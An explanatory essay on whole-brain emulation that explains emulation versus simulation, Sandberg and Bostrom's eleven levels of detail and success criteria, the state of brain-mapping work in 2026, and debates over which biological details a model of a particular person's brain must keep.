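# How faithful a whole-brain emulation must be to count as a human mind

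## What a whole-brain emulation is

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces its inner workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Engineers would build it from a detailed scan of the brain, a process science fiction usually calls uploading. The standard technical treatment is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Nobody has yet built such an emulation of any brain, human or animal. We can still ask what such a model would be, and how closely it would have to follow the original brain to count as a human mind.

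### The parts of a brain

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically. When a neuron's combined inputs reach a threshold, it fires a brief pulse, called a spike, which travels down an output fibre called the axon to a synapse, a junction with another neuron. There the spike sets off a small electrical change that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Spikes depend on ion channels, protein pores in the cell's membrane that let charged atoms through. There are dozens of kinds, and a neuron's mix of them helps determine how readily it fires. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin are chemical signals that work more slowly and change how whole circuits respond.

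A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes it as a large table in which each entry counts the synapses running from one neuron to another. The table omits the exact strength of each synapse, the delay across it and the electrical properties of the cells on either side, all of which affect what the circuit does.

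### From scan to running model

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning the brain, interpreting the scan as a model, and running the model.

The scanning methods that now produce connectomes destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph every slice under an electron microscope. To interpret the images, software traces each fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, such as fusing two neurons into one or ending a fibre too early. The result is a database of cells and synapses, with a type and estimated properties for each. To run the model, a computer starts from some initial state and repeatedly applies the equations for how each part changes from one moment to the next.

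Dead tissue gives only indirect evidence of how a living cell responds, so Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add an earlier step of recording activity in the living brain. These recordings are used to set the parameters that the wiring doesn't determine and to check the finished model. No existing method comes close to recording every neuron in a human brain, and they expect this to remain true for mammals generally. They propose learning how function follows from structure in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the rule to brains where only the structure is available.

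The running model also needs something to sense and something to move. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that an emulation needs to model the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body, and that it may also need a simulated environment. Its builders have to supply the model with input from light, sound and hormones, and turn its output into movement and speech.

### Emulation and simulation

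In ordinary speech the two words are interchangeable. Here they are not, and Sandberg and Bostrom's first footnote draws the line formally. Take a system whose state at time *t* is *x(t)*, with input *I* and output *O*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The function *f* is the update rule, which turns the present state and input into the next state. The function *g* reads the output off the state. A model of the system has a state, an update rule and an output function of its own:

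X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

Start the model in nearly the same state as the original, X(0) = x(0) + ε₂, and feed both the same inputs. If the outputs agree within some tolerance, the model simulates the system. It also emulates the system if F = f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. (The footnote actually writes the tolerance as |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁, which compares states, although the words around it ask for matching outputs. The words make the better definition, since a model that reaches the right output by another route may have no states that anyone could subtract from the original's.)

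A games console, for example, has a state (the contents of its memory and processor), an update rule (the processor's instruction set) and an output (picture and sound). An emulator on a laptop stores the same contents in a different place and physical form, which the relabelling permits, and carries out the same instructions. Old games therefore run on it with their original glitches, including games that the emulator's programmers never played. If a studio instead writes a remake from scratch that looks and sounds like one of those games, it may pass for the original through hours of ordinary play, until someone tries a trick that depended on a bug in the old code. The remake is a simulation, as is a language model that has learnt from someone's diary to write like them, which a later section discusses.

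The laptop emulator also leaves out the voltages inside the console's chips. For most games this makes no difference, though Sandberg and Bostrom point out that reproducing an analogue video effect might require modelling the electronics in detail. So a model is an emulation only at some level of detail. Under their looser working definition, an emulation has all the relevant properties of the original and a simulation has only some, so the distinction depends almost entirely on which properties are relevant. Console designers deliberately kept bits and voltages separate, but nobody designed the brain, and whether it has a comparable dividing line is an empirical question. The line might fall at any of the roadmap's eleven levels of detail, which run from whole brain regions down to quantum interactions.

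Chaos makes the strict definition hard to meet. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow until the two histories are unrelated, so a model with even a tiny initial error will eventually stop matching the original. Three neurons are enough to produce chaos, and brains very probably contain some chaotic dynamics. But brains are also noisy, and people can still think and recognise their friends. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the original might have done. This seems the right standard, because we consider someone the same person after a bad night's sleep even though it changes what they think and do the next day.

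A model can also be an emulation without being a good one. Zanichelli and colleagues set out minimum requirements, including connectivity, cell types, neuromodulation and changes in wiring, but warn that a model could meet them all and still predict the brain poorly. The requirements define the kind of model, so its accuracy has to be measured separately.

### What the project assumes

The first assumption, computability, is that a computer can in principle calculate brain activity, or at least every part of it that affects behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom base this on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which claims that a Turing machine (the standard idealised computer) can compute any function that a physical process computes. They add that the thesis, even if true, does not show that people could build a machine capable of the calculation.

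A second assumption is that one can copy the parts without understanding the whole. The project needs a complete inventory of the brain's components and the local rules by which they affect one another, but not a theory of how they produce intelligence. For instance, if rhythmic firing across the cortex turns out to matter for perception, a model with the right neurons and connections will produce the rhythm even if its builders do not know what it is for. Similarly, the console emulator can run games its programmers never played. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that builders must understand enough to recognise which data matter and to tell whether the model is working. Programmers emulating a console, however, can find what counts as a part in the manufacturer's manual.

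Those assumptions are enough for a model to behave correctly, but having a mind takes more. Multiple realizability is the claim that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials, such as neurons and silicon. Functionalism is a stronger view, and the usual reason for believing this claim. It defines mental states by their causal roles. For example, pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily damage and to cause wincing, worry and the wish for it to stop, regardless of what that state is made of. One can accept multiple realizability without functionalism by holding that some law of nature happens to attach pain to certain brains and certain circuits alike.

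Functionalism alone does not determine how detailed an emulation must be, because functionalists can disagree about how fine-grained the relevant functional roles are. A fairly coarse model might fill the roles of beliefs and desires, but it will not fill roles defined by the behaviour of ion channels.

Sandberg and Bostrom think that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. It would persuade people who already take behaviour as a guide to experience. But someone who thinks that only living tissue can feel would also expect an accurate model to behave like the original, so seeing it do so should not change their mind much. They can accept every technical claim in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap and still deny that the emulation feels anything.

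### Three questions about the result

Suppose somebody scans Anna's brain and runs an emulation of it. Is the emulation a human mind? Is it Anna? Does it care about what Anna cared about?

The answers to these questions can differ. A model with the general organisation of a normal human brain but no particular person's memories might be a human mind without being any existing person. Two perfect copies of Anna would both have her values, but they cannot both be numerically identical with her, because they are not identical with each other. An emulation might remember her whole life but, because of an error in its motivational circuits, no longer care what happens to her children. A machine that works nothing like a human mind might faithfully pursue her aims after her death, as a well-run charitable trust already can.

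Sandberg and Bostrom call a brain emulator a *mind emulation* if it is detailed and correct enough to produce the effects of a mind as experienced from within, and a *person emulation* if that mind is a particular one. Neither definition mentions values. The Oxford workshop set aside identity, ethics and theory of mind to concentrate on the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality. Narrowing the scope this way is sensible, but it means that an engineer's answer to "how much detail is enough?" usually concerns behaviour and brain activity, and may not carry over to the question of whether an emulation counts as a human mind.

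The questions matter most if emulations ever replace biological people altogether. If emulations are not minds, the last people will have died and only machines will still be running. If emulations are human minds but not continuations of the people scanned, humanity will have survived roughly as it does now, with individuals dying and others of their kind taking over, but anyone who paid for a scan to live longer will not have done so. The hardest case to judge is one in which the emulations' values differ from ours. Values drift between generations anyway, and few would say that humanity ended when people stopped caring about what the Romans cared about. But a fault in the scanning process could shift every emulation's values in the same direction at once, and because software is easy to copy, a few faulty scans might supply most of the population. If the resulting minds were human-like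 but indifferent to one another, it would be odd to say that humanity had survived.

### The state of the technology in 2026

Mapping is the most advanced part of this work, and it has gone furthest in very small animals. The worm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, has had a connectome since 1986. A map of a female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, followed in 2024. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together appeared in print on 3 September 2026. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Google Research, one of the partners, calls it the largest brain map to date in *A connectomics milestone*. In mammals, the largest maps cover about a cubic millimetre. The human sample, from the temporal cortex, is 0.00007% of a brain, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons at the time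 of Zanichelli and colleagues' report.

A working brain model needs more information than a wiring map provides. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head, turned towards a smell and ate, and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what scientists had measured from what they had assumed in the brain model behind such work, which Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley published in 2024. The wiring and the number of contacts between cells came from the map. Scientists had used machine learning to guess from the brain images which chemical each synapse uses. Every neuron had the same threshold, time constants and membrane resistance, because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

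The Berkeley model is crude, but it makes testable predictions. When the researchers switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, and the model predicted which cells would relay the signal. They then activated those cells with light in living flies, and some of the predictions held while others did not. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the success was narrow, since the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model did not fly, learn or court. Mineault is blunter about the wave of fly demonstrations that came with the male map, writing that "we have not uploaded flies".

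A realistic gait is weak evidence that a brain model is right if a trained network sits between the brain and the body. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill 2026) describes an experiment in which Tuthill and three colleagues connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The creature walked very much like a fly. The paper calls it "biologically meaningless", because a worm has no legs and its wiring contains nothing about using them, so the walk came from the training. Reviewers at *eLife* rated the evidence for the basic claim as solid but asked for fuller analysis.

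The size of a simulation also doesn't show whether it is an emulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of natural speed. The researchers had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, at a resolution a million times too coarse to show single cells. They had given each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

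No model of any animal has all the components that Schons thinks an emulation needs. When he and his co-authors scored published models on ten dimensions, none scored well on all ten. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle where one co-author works, relayed estimates of three to eight years for a full emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish and a few decades for a human. The worm C. elegans is a reason for caution about these estimates. Its wiring has been available for forty years, and a model of its neurons would fit on a 1980s computer chip. But the worm squirms under the microscope, and the best recordings still capture only about half of its neurons, for a few minutes at a time.

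## Levels of detail and criteria of success

Anyone who claims to have emulated a brain should be able to say how small the parts of the model are and what the finished model can do. Sandberg and Bostrom rank models by the smallest kind of part they represent, using eleven levels of detail, and by what they achieve, using success criteria labelled 1a to 6c. More detail doesn't necessarily bring more success, though people tend to confuse the two scales because they expect it to. A model of every molecule in a brain could contain so many errors that it never wakes up, while a much coarser model might conceivably hold a conversation.

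### The eleven levels

The levels are adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the 2007 workshop. Higher numbers mean finer detail, and from level 4 onwards each level includes everything in the previous one and adds something. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the memory needed to hold a human brain at each level, and the arithmetic operations per second needed to run one in real time.

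| Level | What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | ? | ? |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | About 100,000 regions, joined by wiring common to the whole species | 0.00003 | ? |
| 3. Analog network population | Groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
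| 4. Spiking neural network | Adds the firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
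| 8. States of protein complexes | Adds how proteins have joined into larger units | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Adds where those units sit inside the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | Adds the position of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | ? | ? |

These figures come from simple multiplication. Level 5, for example, divides each neuron into about ten thousand compartments, short stretches of the cell that each have a single voltage, which makes 10¹⁵ compartments in the whole brain. If each compartment takes a thousand operations per time step, and there are ten thousand steps per second, the total is 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations per second. Most of the jump from level 9 to level 10 comes from the number of steps, which rises to 10¹⁵ per second because molecules move so quickly.

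Sandberg and Bostrom used the estimates to calculate when a million dollars would buy enough processing power for different levels of emulation. If supercomputers kept improving at the rate of the time, this would happen in 2019 for level 4, 2033 for level 5, 2044 for level 6 and 2111 for level 10. At the slower rate of ordinary computers, the dates would be 2042, 2068, 2087 and 2201. They call the underlying numbers "quite debatable", and later work has not made them much firmer. On their report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human-scale model would need 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes and about 10¹⁹ operations per second. Their estimate there for a mouse brain is 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, at least fifty times the figure in the same team's preprint. They think the bottleneck, which in 2008 seemed to be processing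 speed, is now memory and the links between processors.

Coarse models need less computing than detailed ones, but building them takes much more understanding of the brain. A programmer working at level 1 would have to know how the brain represents what a person believes, which nobody knows. At level 10 the physics is familiar, but someone has to find out where 10²⁵ molecules are. Builders who want to copy a brain without understanding it therefore have reason to model it in fine detail, despite the extra computing. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the earliest emulations to need more detail than later ones, since at first nobody will know what they can safely leave out.

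### The 2007 poll

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus appeared to be that an emulation would need detail at levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought some elements of levels 8 to 9 might be necessary, at least initially, although most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 to 5. Because of the poll's result, Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on levels 4 to 6.

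This poll is limited evidence. The acknowledgements name thirteen participants, including some philosophers and an economist, and the roadmap doesn't give the wording of the question or a full count of the answers. More importantly, it doesn't specify what the emulation was supposed to achieve. Someone who wants a model that sleeps and wakes like a human brain may need much less detail than someone who hopes to survive death as an emulation.

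Fiala thought an emulation needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain. The table shows why. The wiring at level 2 is the same for every member of the species, and level 3 has 10⁸ populations for 10¹¹ neurons, so about a thousand neurons share each average. If Anna differs from her neighbour in which of those thousand cells connect to which others, the average does not record that difference. Fiala thought full accuracy would probably take level 6 or finer, because ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell, adaptation in proteins and the randomness of synapses all contribute to what a neuron computes. Other participants thought that capturing individuality alone required level 5.

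The participants also agreed on a scan resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres for levels 4 to 6, which means images with points 5 nanometres across, taken from slices 50 nanometres thick. The thinnest axons, and the necks of the small spines on which many synapses sit, are about 50 nanometres wide or less, so a blurrier image could miss a connection altogether. Today's projects use points of roughly 15 nanometres in every direction, according to Schons in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. Even a sharp electron microscope image of a neuron's shape reveals very little about which ion channels or receptors the neuron has, and those are what distinguish level 5 from level 4.

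### The success criteria

The lowest criteria concern data. Criterion 1a is a parts list, which records every kind of object in the brain at a given size, along with its properties and interactions. Criterion 1b is a complete three-dimensional scan. Combining the two gives criterion 2, a database in which each object in the scanned brain has a counterpart. Sandberg and Bostrom count these as milestones rather than emulations, since nothing is running yet.

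A model meets criterion 3 if it runs and produces a good range of the basic activity typical of its species, such as slow-wave sleep or a waking state. To meet criterion 4, it must produce the full range of human behaviour and learn as people do. It meets criterion 5, individual brain emulation, if its activity is characteristic of one particular brain. If that brain came from an animal, people who knew the animal should be able to recognise it in the emulation's behaviour.

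The last three criteria concern what most people would want to know. An emulation meets 6a if it can fill a social role, such as doing all the tasks of some human job, and be accepted in that role. It meets 6b if it has the same kind of conscious experiences as the original brain would have had. It meets 6c if it is a continuation of the original mind, so that Anna, before her scan, has the same self-interested reason to worry about the emulation's toothache next year as she would have about her own.

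Sandberg and Bostrom list criteria 6a, 6b and 6c "for completeness" but decline to examine them. They say it is not obvious how the three relate to one another, or how far meeting criteria 4 and 5 would guarantee meeting them. So when they call a level of detail sufficient in the roadmap, they mean sufficient for criteria 1 to 5 at most. No criterion mentions values. The closest is criterion 5, which requires the emulation to keep most of the original's memories and skills.

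Criterion 6a also fits awkwardly into the sequence. An emulation with a normal human brain but no particular person's memories could be trained as an accountant, and would then meet 6a without meeting 5. This example doesn't work for the most demanding version of 6a, in which the emulation passes as a specific person to people who know that person (a test discussed in a later section). The roadmap confusingly also calls 6a "person emulation", which it defines elsewhere as the emulation of a particular mind. Something that did Anna's job perfectly and felt nothing would be a person emulation according to the table of criteria, but not according to the definition.

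An assumption called scale separation, which the next section examines, connects the two scales. If it holds at level 5, for example, a complete and accurate database at that level is enough for the running model to meet one or more of the higher criteria. The assumption is hardly needed at the most detailed end of the scale. Sandberg and Bostrom think that a simulation of every particle in a brain would plausibly meet all the criteria, and that an atom-for-atom physical copy would too, with the possible exception of 6c.

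### What it takes to be closest to Anna

Criterion 5 is the only one of the first five that concerns a particular person. It requires the emulation's activity to be "more similar to the activity of the original brain than any other brain". This definition is odd because an emulation could meet it while resembling the original poorly, as long as it resembled every other brain even less.

The sentence has two readings. Let *d* be the distance between the activity of two brains on some measure, and let *A* be Anna, *E* her emulation and *B* any other person. Then the criterion might mean either of these:

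d(E, A) < d(E, B): the emulation is more like Anna than it is like anyone else.

d(E, A) < d(B, A): the emulation is more like Anna than anyone else is.

Suppose the person most like Anna is her sister Bea, at a distance of 10 from her. The emulation has a fault that no human brain has, such as responses that are all far too weak. This fault puts it at a distance of 50 from Anna, at right angles to the ways in which people differ. By Pythagoras, its distance from Bea is √(50² + 10²), or about 51. The emulation passes on the first reading because it is closer to Anna than to Bea, even though Bea is five times closer to Anna than the emulation is. A caricature of the prime minister passes in the same way, because it looks more like the prime minister than like any other politician, even if it doesn't look much like a human face.

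On the second reading, the emulation fails because Bea is more like Anna than it is. But this reading still makes the standard depend on other people. If we measure similarity by exactly which neurons connect to which, nobody else's brain will come close to matching Anna's, so a model with a tenth of her connections right could well pass.

Other requirements limit what the definition allows. The criteria form a hierarchy, so an emulation that meets criterion 5 should also meet criterion 4 and show the full range of human behaviour, which no caricature of a brain will have. The requirement to keep most memories and skills is a further limit, but "most" is vague. If Anna is 45, an emulation could keep most of her memories but lose those of the last ten years, in which she married and had two children.

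A better standard would compare Anna with herself. Her brain's activity differs between Tuesday and Wednesday, and we could require the emulation to differ from her by no more than that. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest coping with chaos by keeping the model's errors smaller than the brain's own noise, and this standard applies their suggestion to a whole person. It is demanding, and someone would still have to choose how to measure the difference, but the result would not depend on who else is alive.

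### Level, accuracy and completeness

A model's level of detail is a poor guide to how good it is. The Berkeley model of the fly brain uses the wiring of an actual fly but treats every neuron as an identical unit, which puts it at about level 4. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort that began in 2005, built models of up to 4.2 million rat neurons, less than a tenth of a rat's brain. The cells were much more detailed, at about level 5, but the builders had to rely on assumptions about how the neurons connect. Despite its higher level, the rat model is a much worse emulation of a particular brain than the fly model, because its wiring was not copied from an actual rat.

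Level of detail is distinct from accuracy, which is how closely the model's parts and activity match the brain's, and from completeness, which is how much of the brain the model includes. An incomplete model may leave out whole regions, or it may leave out one kind of part everywhere, such as the non-neuronal cells called glia. Sandberg and Bostrom also allow the level of detail to vary within an emulation, with fine detail in some places and coarse detail in others.

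Zanichelli and colleagues therefore replace the single scale with seven dimensions and grade a model on each one separately. Most usefully, this separates features that the 2008 levels group together. Under the 2008 levels, a model that represents neuromodulation must be at level 5, which also requires modeling ion channels. In the newer scheme, a model can have very simple neurons and several interacting neuromodulators. The last column of the table gives the minimum for calling a model an emulation, as worded on the report's website.

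| Dimension | Lowest grade | Highest grade | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Complete, verified connectome | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | About all the brain's neurons |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly with non-neuronal cells | Diverse types |
| Plasticity (changes in connections) | None | Connections grow and disappear | Not mentioned |
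| Neuron model | Unspecified | Several compartments per neuron | Point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several systems with feedback | Not mentioned |
| Time resolution | No representation of time | Microseconds or faster | Timescale of spikes |

A point neuron is a model neuron with no spatial extent, in effect a single compartment. The minimum is therefore about level 4 in the 2008 numbering, at the coarse end of the workshop's consensus. It also allows fixed connections, so a human model could qualify as a minimal brain emulation even if it could never form a lasting new memory. Such a model would fail criterion 4, which requires a human capacity to learn.

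Completeness is hard to define. In the preprint, a model covers the "whole brain" if it includes 90% of the neurons, while the website's threshold is 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The Berkeley model has over 127,000 of a fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, about 91%, so it meets only the preprint's threshold. Neither threshold depends on which neurons are missing. People cannot form new memories of events without a hippocampus, but it makes up far less than 5% of the human brain, so an otherwise complete model without one would meet both thresholds. In the worm *C. elegans*, each of the 302 neurons does a different job, so losing a tenth of them might be more like losing thirty brain regions.

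Zanichelli and colleagues measure accuracy, which they call faithfulness, separately from the seven dimensions. Some of the dimensions have names that suggest accuracy, but "neuronal accuracy", for example, refers only to the type of neuron model. The ZAPBench benchmark illustrates why they are right to keep faithfulness separate. It tests how well a program can forecast the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish from their recent activity. Schons reports that the first entrants included programs that treat the recording as a video and predict what comes next. Such a program might forecast very well without containing any model neurons, while a minimal brain emulation might forecast badly.

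Schons uses "faithful" in a different sense. He defines a "biologically faithful brain emulation" by a list of components, which is longer than the minimum. It includes neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and a virtual body. A model could have every component on the list, with the wrong values throughout, and predict nothing correctly, yet still be faithful in his sense. He does distinguish biological accuracy from accuracy of behaviour, and says it is "absolutely unclear" how much accuracy it would take to preserve someone's identity.

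### Koene's objection

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the 2007 workshop and had proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, came to think that the 2008 report was not really a roadmap. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, he said that it dealt almost exclusively with acquiring structural data and did not explicitly address system identification. System identification is an engineering term for working out what an unknown device does by measuring its inputs and outputs. To apply it to the brain, a researcher chooses a part of the brain, decides which signals entering and leaving it matter, and finds a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. In a computer chip, for example, the relevant signals are voltages above or below a threshold, and the heat the chip gives off is irrelevant.

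Koene's example is the work of Ted Berger, who was developing an artificial replacement for part of the hippocampus. Berger fitted what mathematicians call a Volterra expansion, which in its simplest form predicts the output *y* of a piece of tissue from the history of its input *x*:

y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(i) x(t−i) + Σ Σ k₂(i, j) x(t−i) x(t−j) + …

Here *k₁(i)* is the effect of a spike that arrived *i* moments ago, and *k₂(i, j)* is the extra effect of two spikes that arrived *i* and *j* moments ago, beyond their separate effects. The values of *k₁* and *k₂* come from recordings, and the equation does not represent ion channels or proteins.

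A model that treats part of the brain as a box and ignores its contents only simulates that part, but the same is true of the smallest parts of any emulation. At level 4 the boxes are neurons, and at level 5 they are compartments. An emulation consists of many small simulations connected the way the brain connects the originals, so choosing a level of detail means choosing the size of the boxes. Koene therefore thinks system identification comes before any question about levels. We have to decide which signals count before we can tell whether a box is small enough, and that decision depends on what would make the emulation satisfactory.

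Muehlhauser asked Koene specifically about criterion 6a. Koene answered that an emulation would need a mixture of levels, though he called this "strictly a hunch!" He thought the timing and pattern of spikes would often be enough, since spikes carry sensory input, drive muscles and govern the strengthening of synapses, but that some parts of the model would need more detail. He also distinguished the detail in the running model from the detail in the data used to build it. Researchers might study every protein in representative tissue samples to learn how to set the model's parameters, without ever mapping the proteins of a whole brain. For this reason he asked readers not to summarise his answer as "spiking neural networks".

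The criticism of the 2008 report is mostly fair. Sandberg and Bostrom devote about one page to estimating the model's parameters and fifteen to scanning, though they do list parameter estimation as a step and say that inferring the functional properties of neurons and synapses will take "a research push".

The 2025 report takes the problem much more seriously. Zanichelli and colleagues ask for recordings of the living brain, but warn that passive recordings often fit several sets of parameters equally well. If two neurons always fire together, the first may be driving the second, or a third may be driving both. The quickest way to find out is to silence the first and see whether the second still fires. The report therefore calls for researchers to stimulate and silence neurons systematically and build a map, called an effectome, of how strongly each neuron influences the others. This is a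 form of system identification that treats each neuron as a black box.

Their grading scheme doesn't include it. A model whose neurons all had several compartments and the same guessed parameters would receive the top grade for its neuron model. The guesses would show up only when someone measured the model's faithfulness, but the report sets no threshold for faithfulness and says the field has no standard tests of it. Koene has since worked on this gap. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes using tests of function to decide how much fidelity modelers can give up (described in a later section).

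The 2025 report offers a plan that reasonably answers Koene's objection for small animals. Its approach for people depends on being able to set the parameters from the scan, using a rule learnt in those animals. Zanichelli and colleagues list finding such a rule among the unsolved problems, and a rule that worked in a fly might still fail in a human cortex.

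## Which biological details an emulation needs

A brain contains far more physical detail than any computer could represent, so an emulation is practical only if its builders can leave most of that detail out. Whether they can depends partly on physics, since we can ignore the small parts of some systems but not others, and mostly on how neurons work. Researchers have begun to study the neurons by building models that lack some biological detail and comparing them with living animals.

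### Scale separation

Builders of an emulation need the brain to have what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Two processes that differ enough in size, energy or speed, usually by orders of magnitude, can become uncoupled, so that we can predict the larger or slower one without tracking the other. The scale at which this happens is a cut-off, and a model can replace everything below it with a summary.

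Their main example is a laser. The atoms in a laser react to the surrounding light almost at once, while the light itself builds up much more slowly. At any moment, therefore, the number of atoms ready to emit light depends only on how much light there already is. A standard textbook model needs just one variable, the number of photons *n*:

dn/dt = G(N₀ − αn)n − kn

Here *N₀* is the number of atoms the power supply would keep excited without laser light, *α* is how much each photon reduces that number, *G* is how readily an excited atom adds a photon, and *k* is the rate at which photons escape. The equation has no variables for individual atoms, yet it predicts that the laser switches on when *GN₀* exceeds *k*.

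Turbulence is the opposite case. In a fast river, large eddies break up into smaller and smaller ones, with no gap in size at which a modeller could stop. A small eddy that the model omits can alter its larger neighbours and eventually the whole flow. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that predicting such a system requires simulating its entire microscale. If brains are like this at every scale, a model must include the smallest scale to be an emulation, because any causes it omitted would keep making the real brain diverge from it. They accept that this would make whole-brain emulation infeasible.

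But even turbulence has a smallest scale. Viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies, which in air are often around a millimetre across, and below that size engineers can treat air as a continuous fluid and ignore its molecules. So finding no cut-off at one scale doesn't show that there is none at a smaller one. A brain might have no cut-off at the level of whole neurons but still have one at the level of chemical concentrations.

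Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a simple rule for how a synapse passes on signals and changes strength might replace the chemistry inside it. If not, an emulation might track concentrations of molecules instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that an emulation could model the activity of minicolumns, small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex, instead of the activity of each neuron. An emulation could probably leave out detail below the level of atoms, but this would be of little use because simulating the atoms would take so much computing power.

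They also cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. I think this is evidence only against cut-offs above the neuron, because a model that averages over minicolumns would lose the event. I don't think the visible effect of such a small cause is evidence against scale separation in general, since a model with individual neurons would include it.

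### Errors smaller than the brain's noise

Even a model with its cut-off in the right place will contain errors, and chaos will make some of them grow. The softer standard mentioned earlier requires only that the errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. If the brain's next state is *f(I, x(t))* plus a random disturbance of typical size *σ*, and the model's update rule differs from *f* by an error *δ*, then *δ* should be smaller than *σ*.

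The standard is too lenient about errors that always point the same way. Random disturbances of size *σ* per step partly cancel, so their total after *n* steps is typically about *σ√n*, while a constant error of *δ* per step adds up to *δn*. The constant error is larger once *n* exceeds *(σ/δ)²*. If *δ* is a tenth of *σ*, that takes a hundred steps, or a hundredth of a second at the ten thousand steps per second a level 5 model might run.

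Feedback in the brain pulls its activity back to normal, so most errors in an emulation won't build up over time. The dangerous errors affect quantities that change slowly and have weaker feedback, such as the strengths of synapses. If a model's learning rule strengthened synapses slightly too much every day, the fault would not show up in an hour's recording, but it could ruin the emulation after a year. Builders would have to compare the model's errors with the brain's natural noise over months as well as milliseconds.

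### Hanson's insulation argument

In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that there is good reason to expect some limited level of biological detail to be enough for emulation, even though no one has yet identified that level. A signal processor is a device that maintains an intended relation between inputs and outputs, and it has vastly more physical variables than signals. If the other variables often disturbed the signals, the device would not do its job, so a working signal processor must keep the two mostly separate. Brains process signals, and natural selection has improved them over millions of years, so we should expect their signals to be well insulated from most of their physical detail. To emulate a brain, we would need a good model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and could ignore the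 rest.

Hanson was replying to the writer Tim Lee, who had objected that the brain, unlike a computer, has no designer's specification, so modellers have to guess which details matter. Lee expected small errors in each neuron to compound, as they do in weather forecasts. Hanson answered that weather, unlike the brain, has no function, and nothing has selected storms to keep their large-scale behaviour independent of individual raindrops.

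The noise standard also weakens Lee's comparison. A forecast that diverges from the real weather after two weeks has failed as a forecast, but it may still describe weather that could have happened. Lee's point about the missing specification is harder to answer, because even if most of the brain's variables are irrelevant, we can't tell from the argument which ones.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, complained at Econlib (2012) that Hanson's theories of minds as signal processors are "eccentric tautologies". That seems too harsh for the insulation argument, which makes a prediction that could be false. But calling the brain a signal processor doesn't identify its signals. If the concentration of some protein affects what a neuron does next, we can call it a signal too, and then the insulation argument gives us no reason to leave it out of an emulation.

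Hanson's evidence is that people tolerate a lot of interference with their brains. They carry on after a knock on the head, and can do most jobs on moderate doses of drugs that act directly on neurotransmitters. When he wrote his post, about 200,000 people heard through cochlear implants, which don't simulate the tissue they replace. About twenty electrodes replace several thousand sensory cells, but the brain receiving the new signals is still biological and spends months learning to interpret them. In an emulation, every part is a model, including the parts that would have to adapt to faults in the others.

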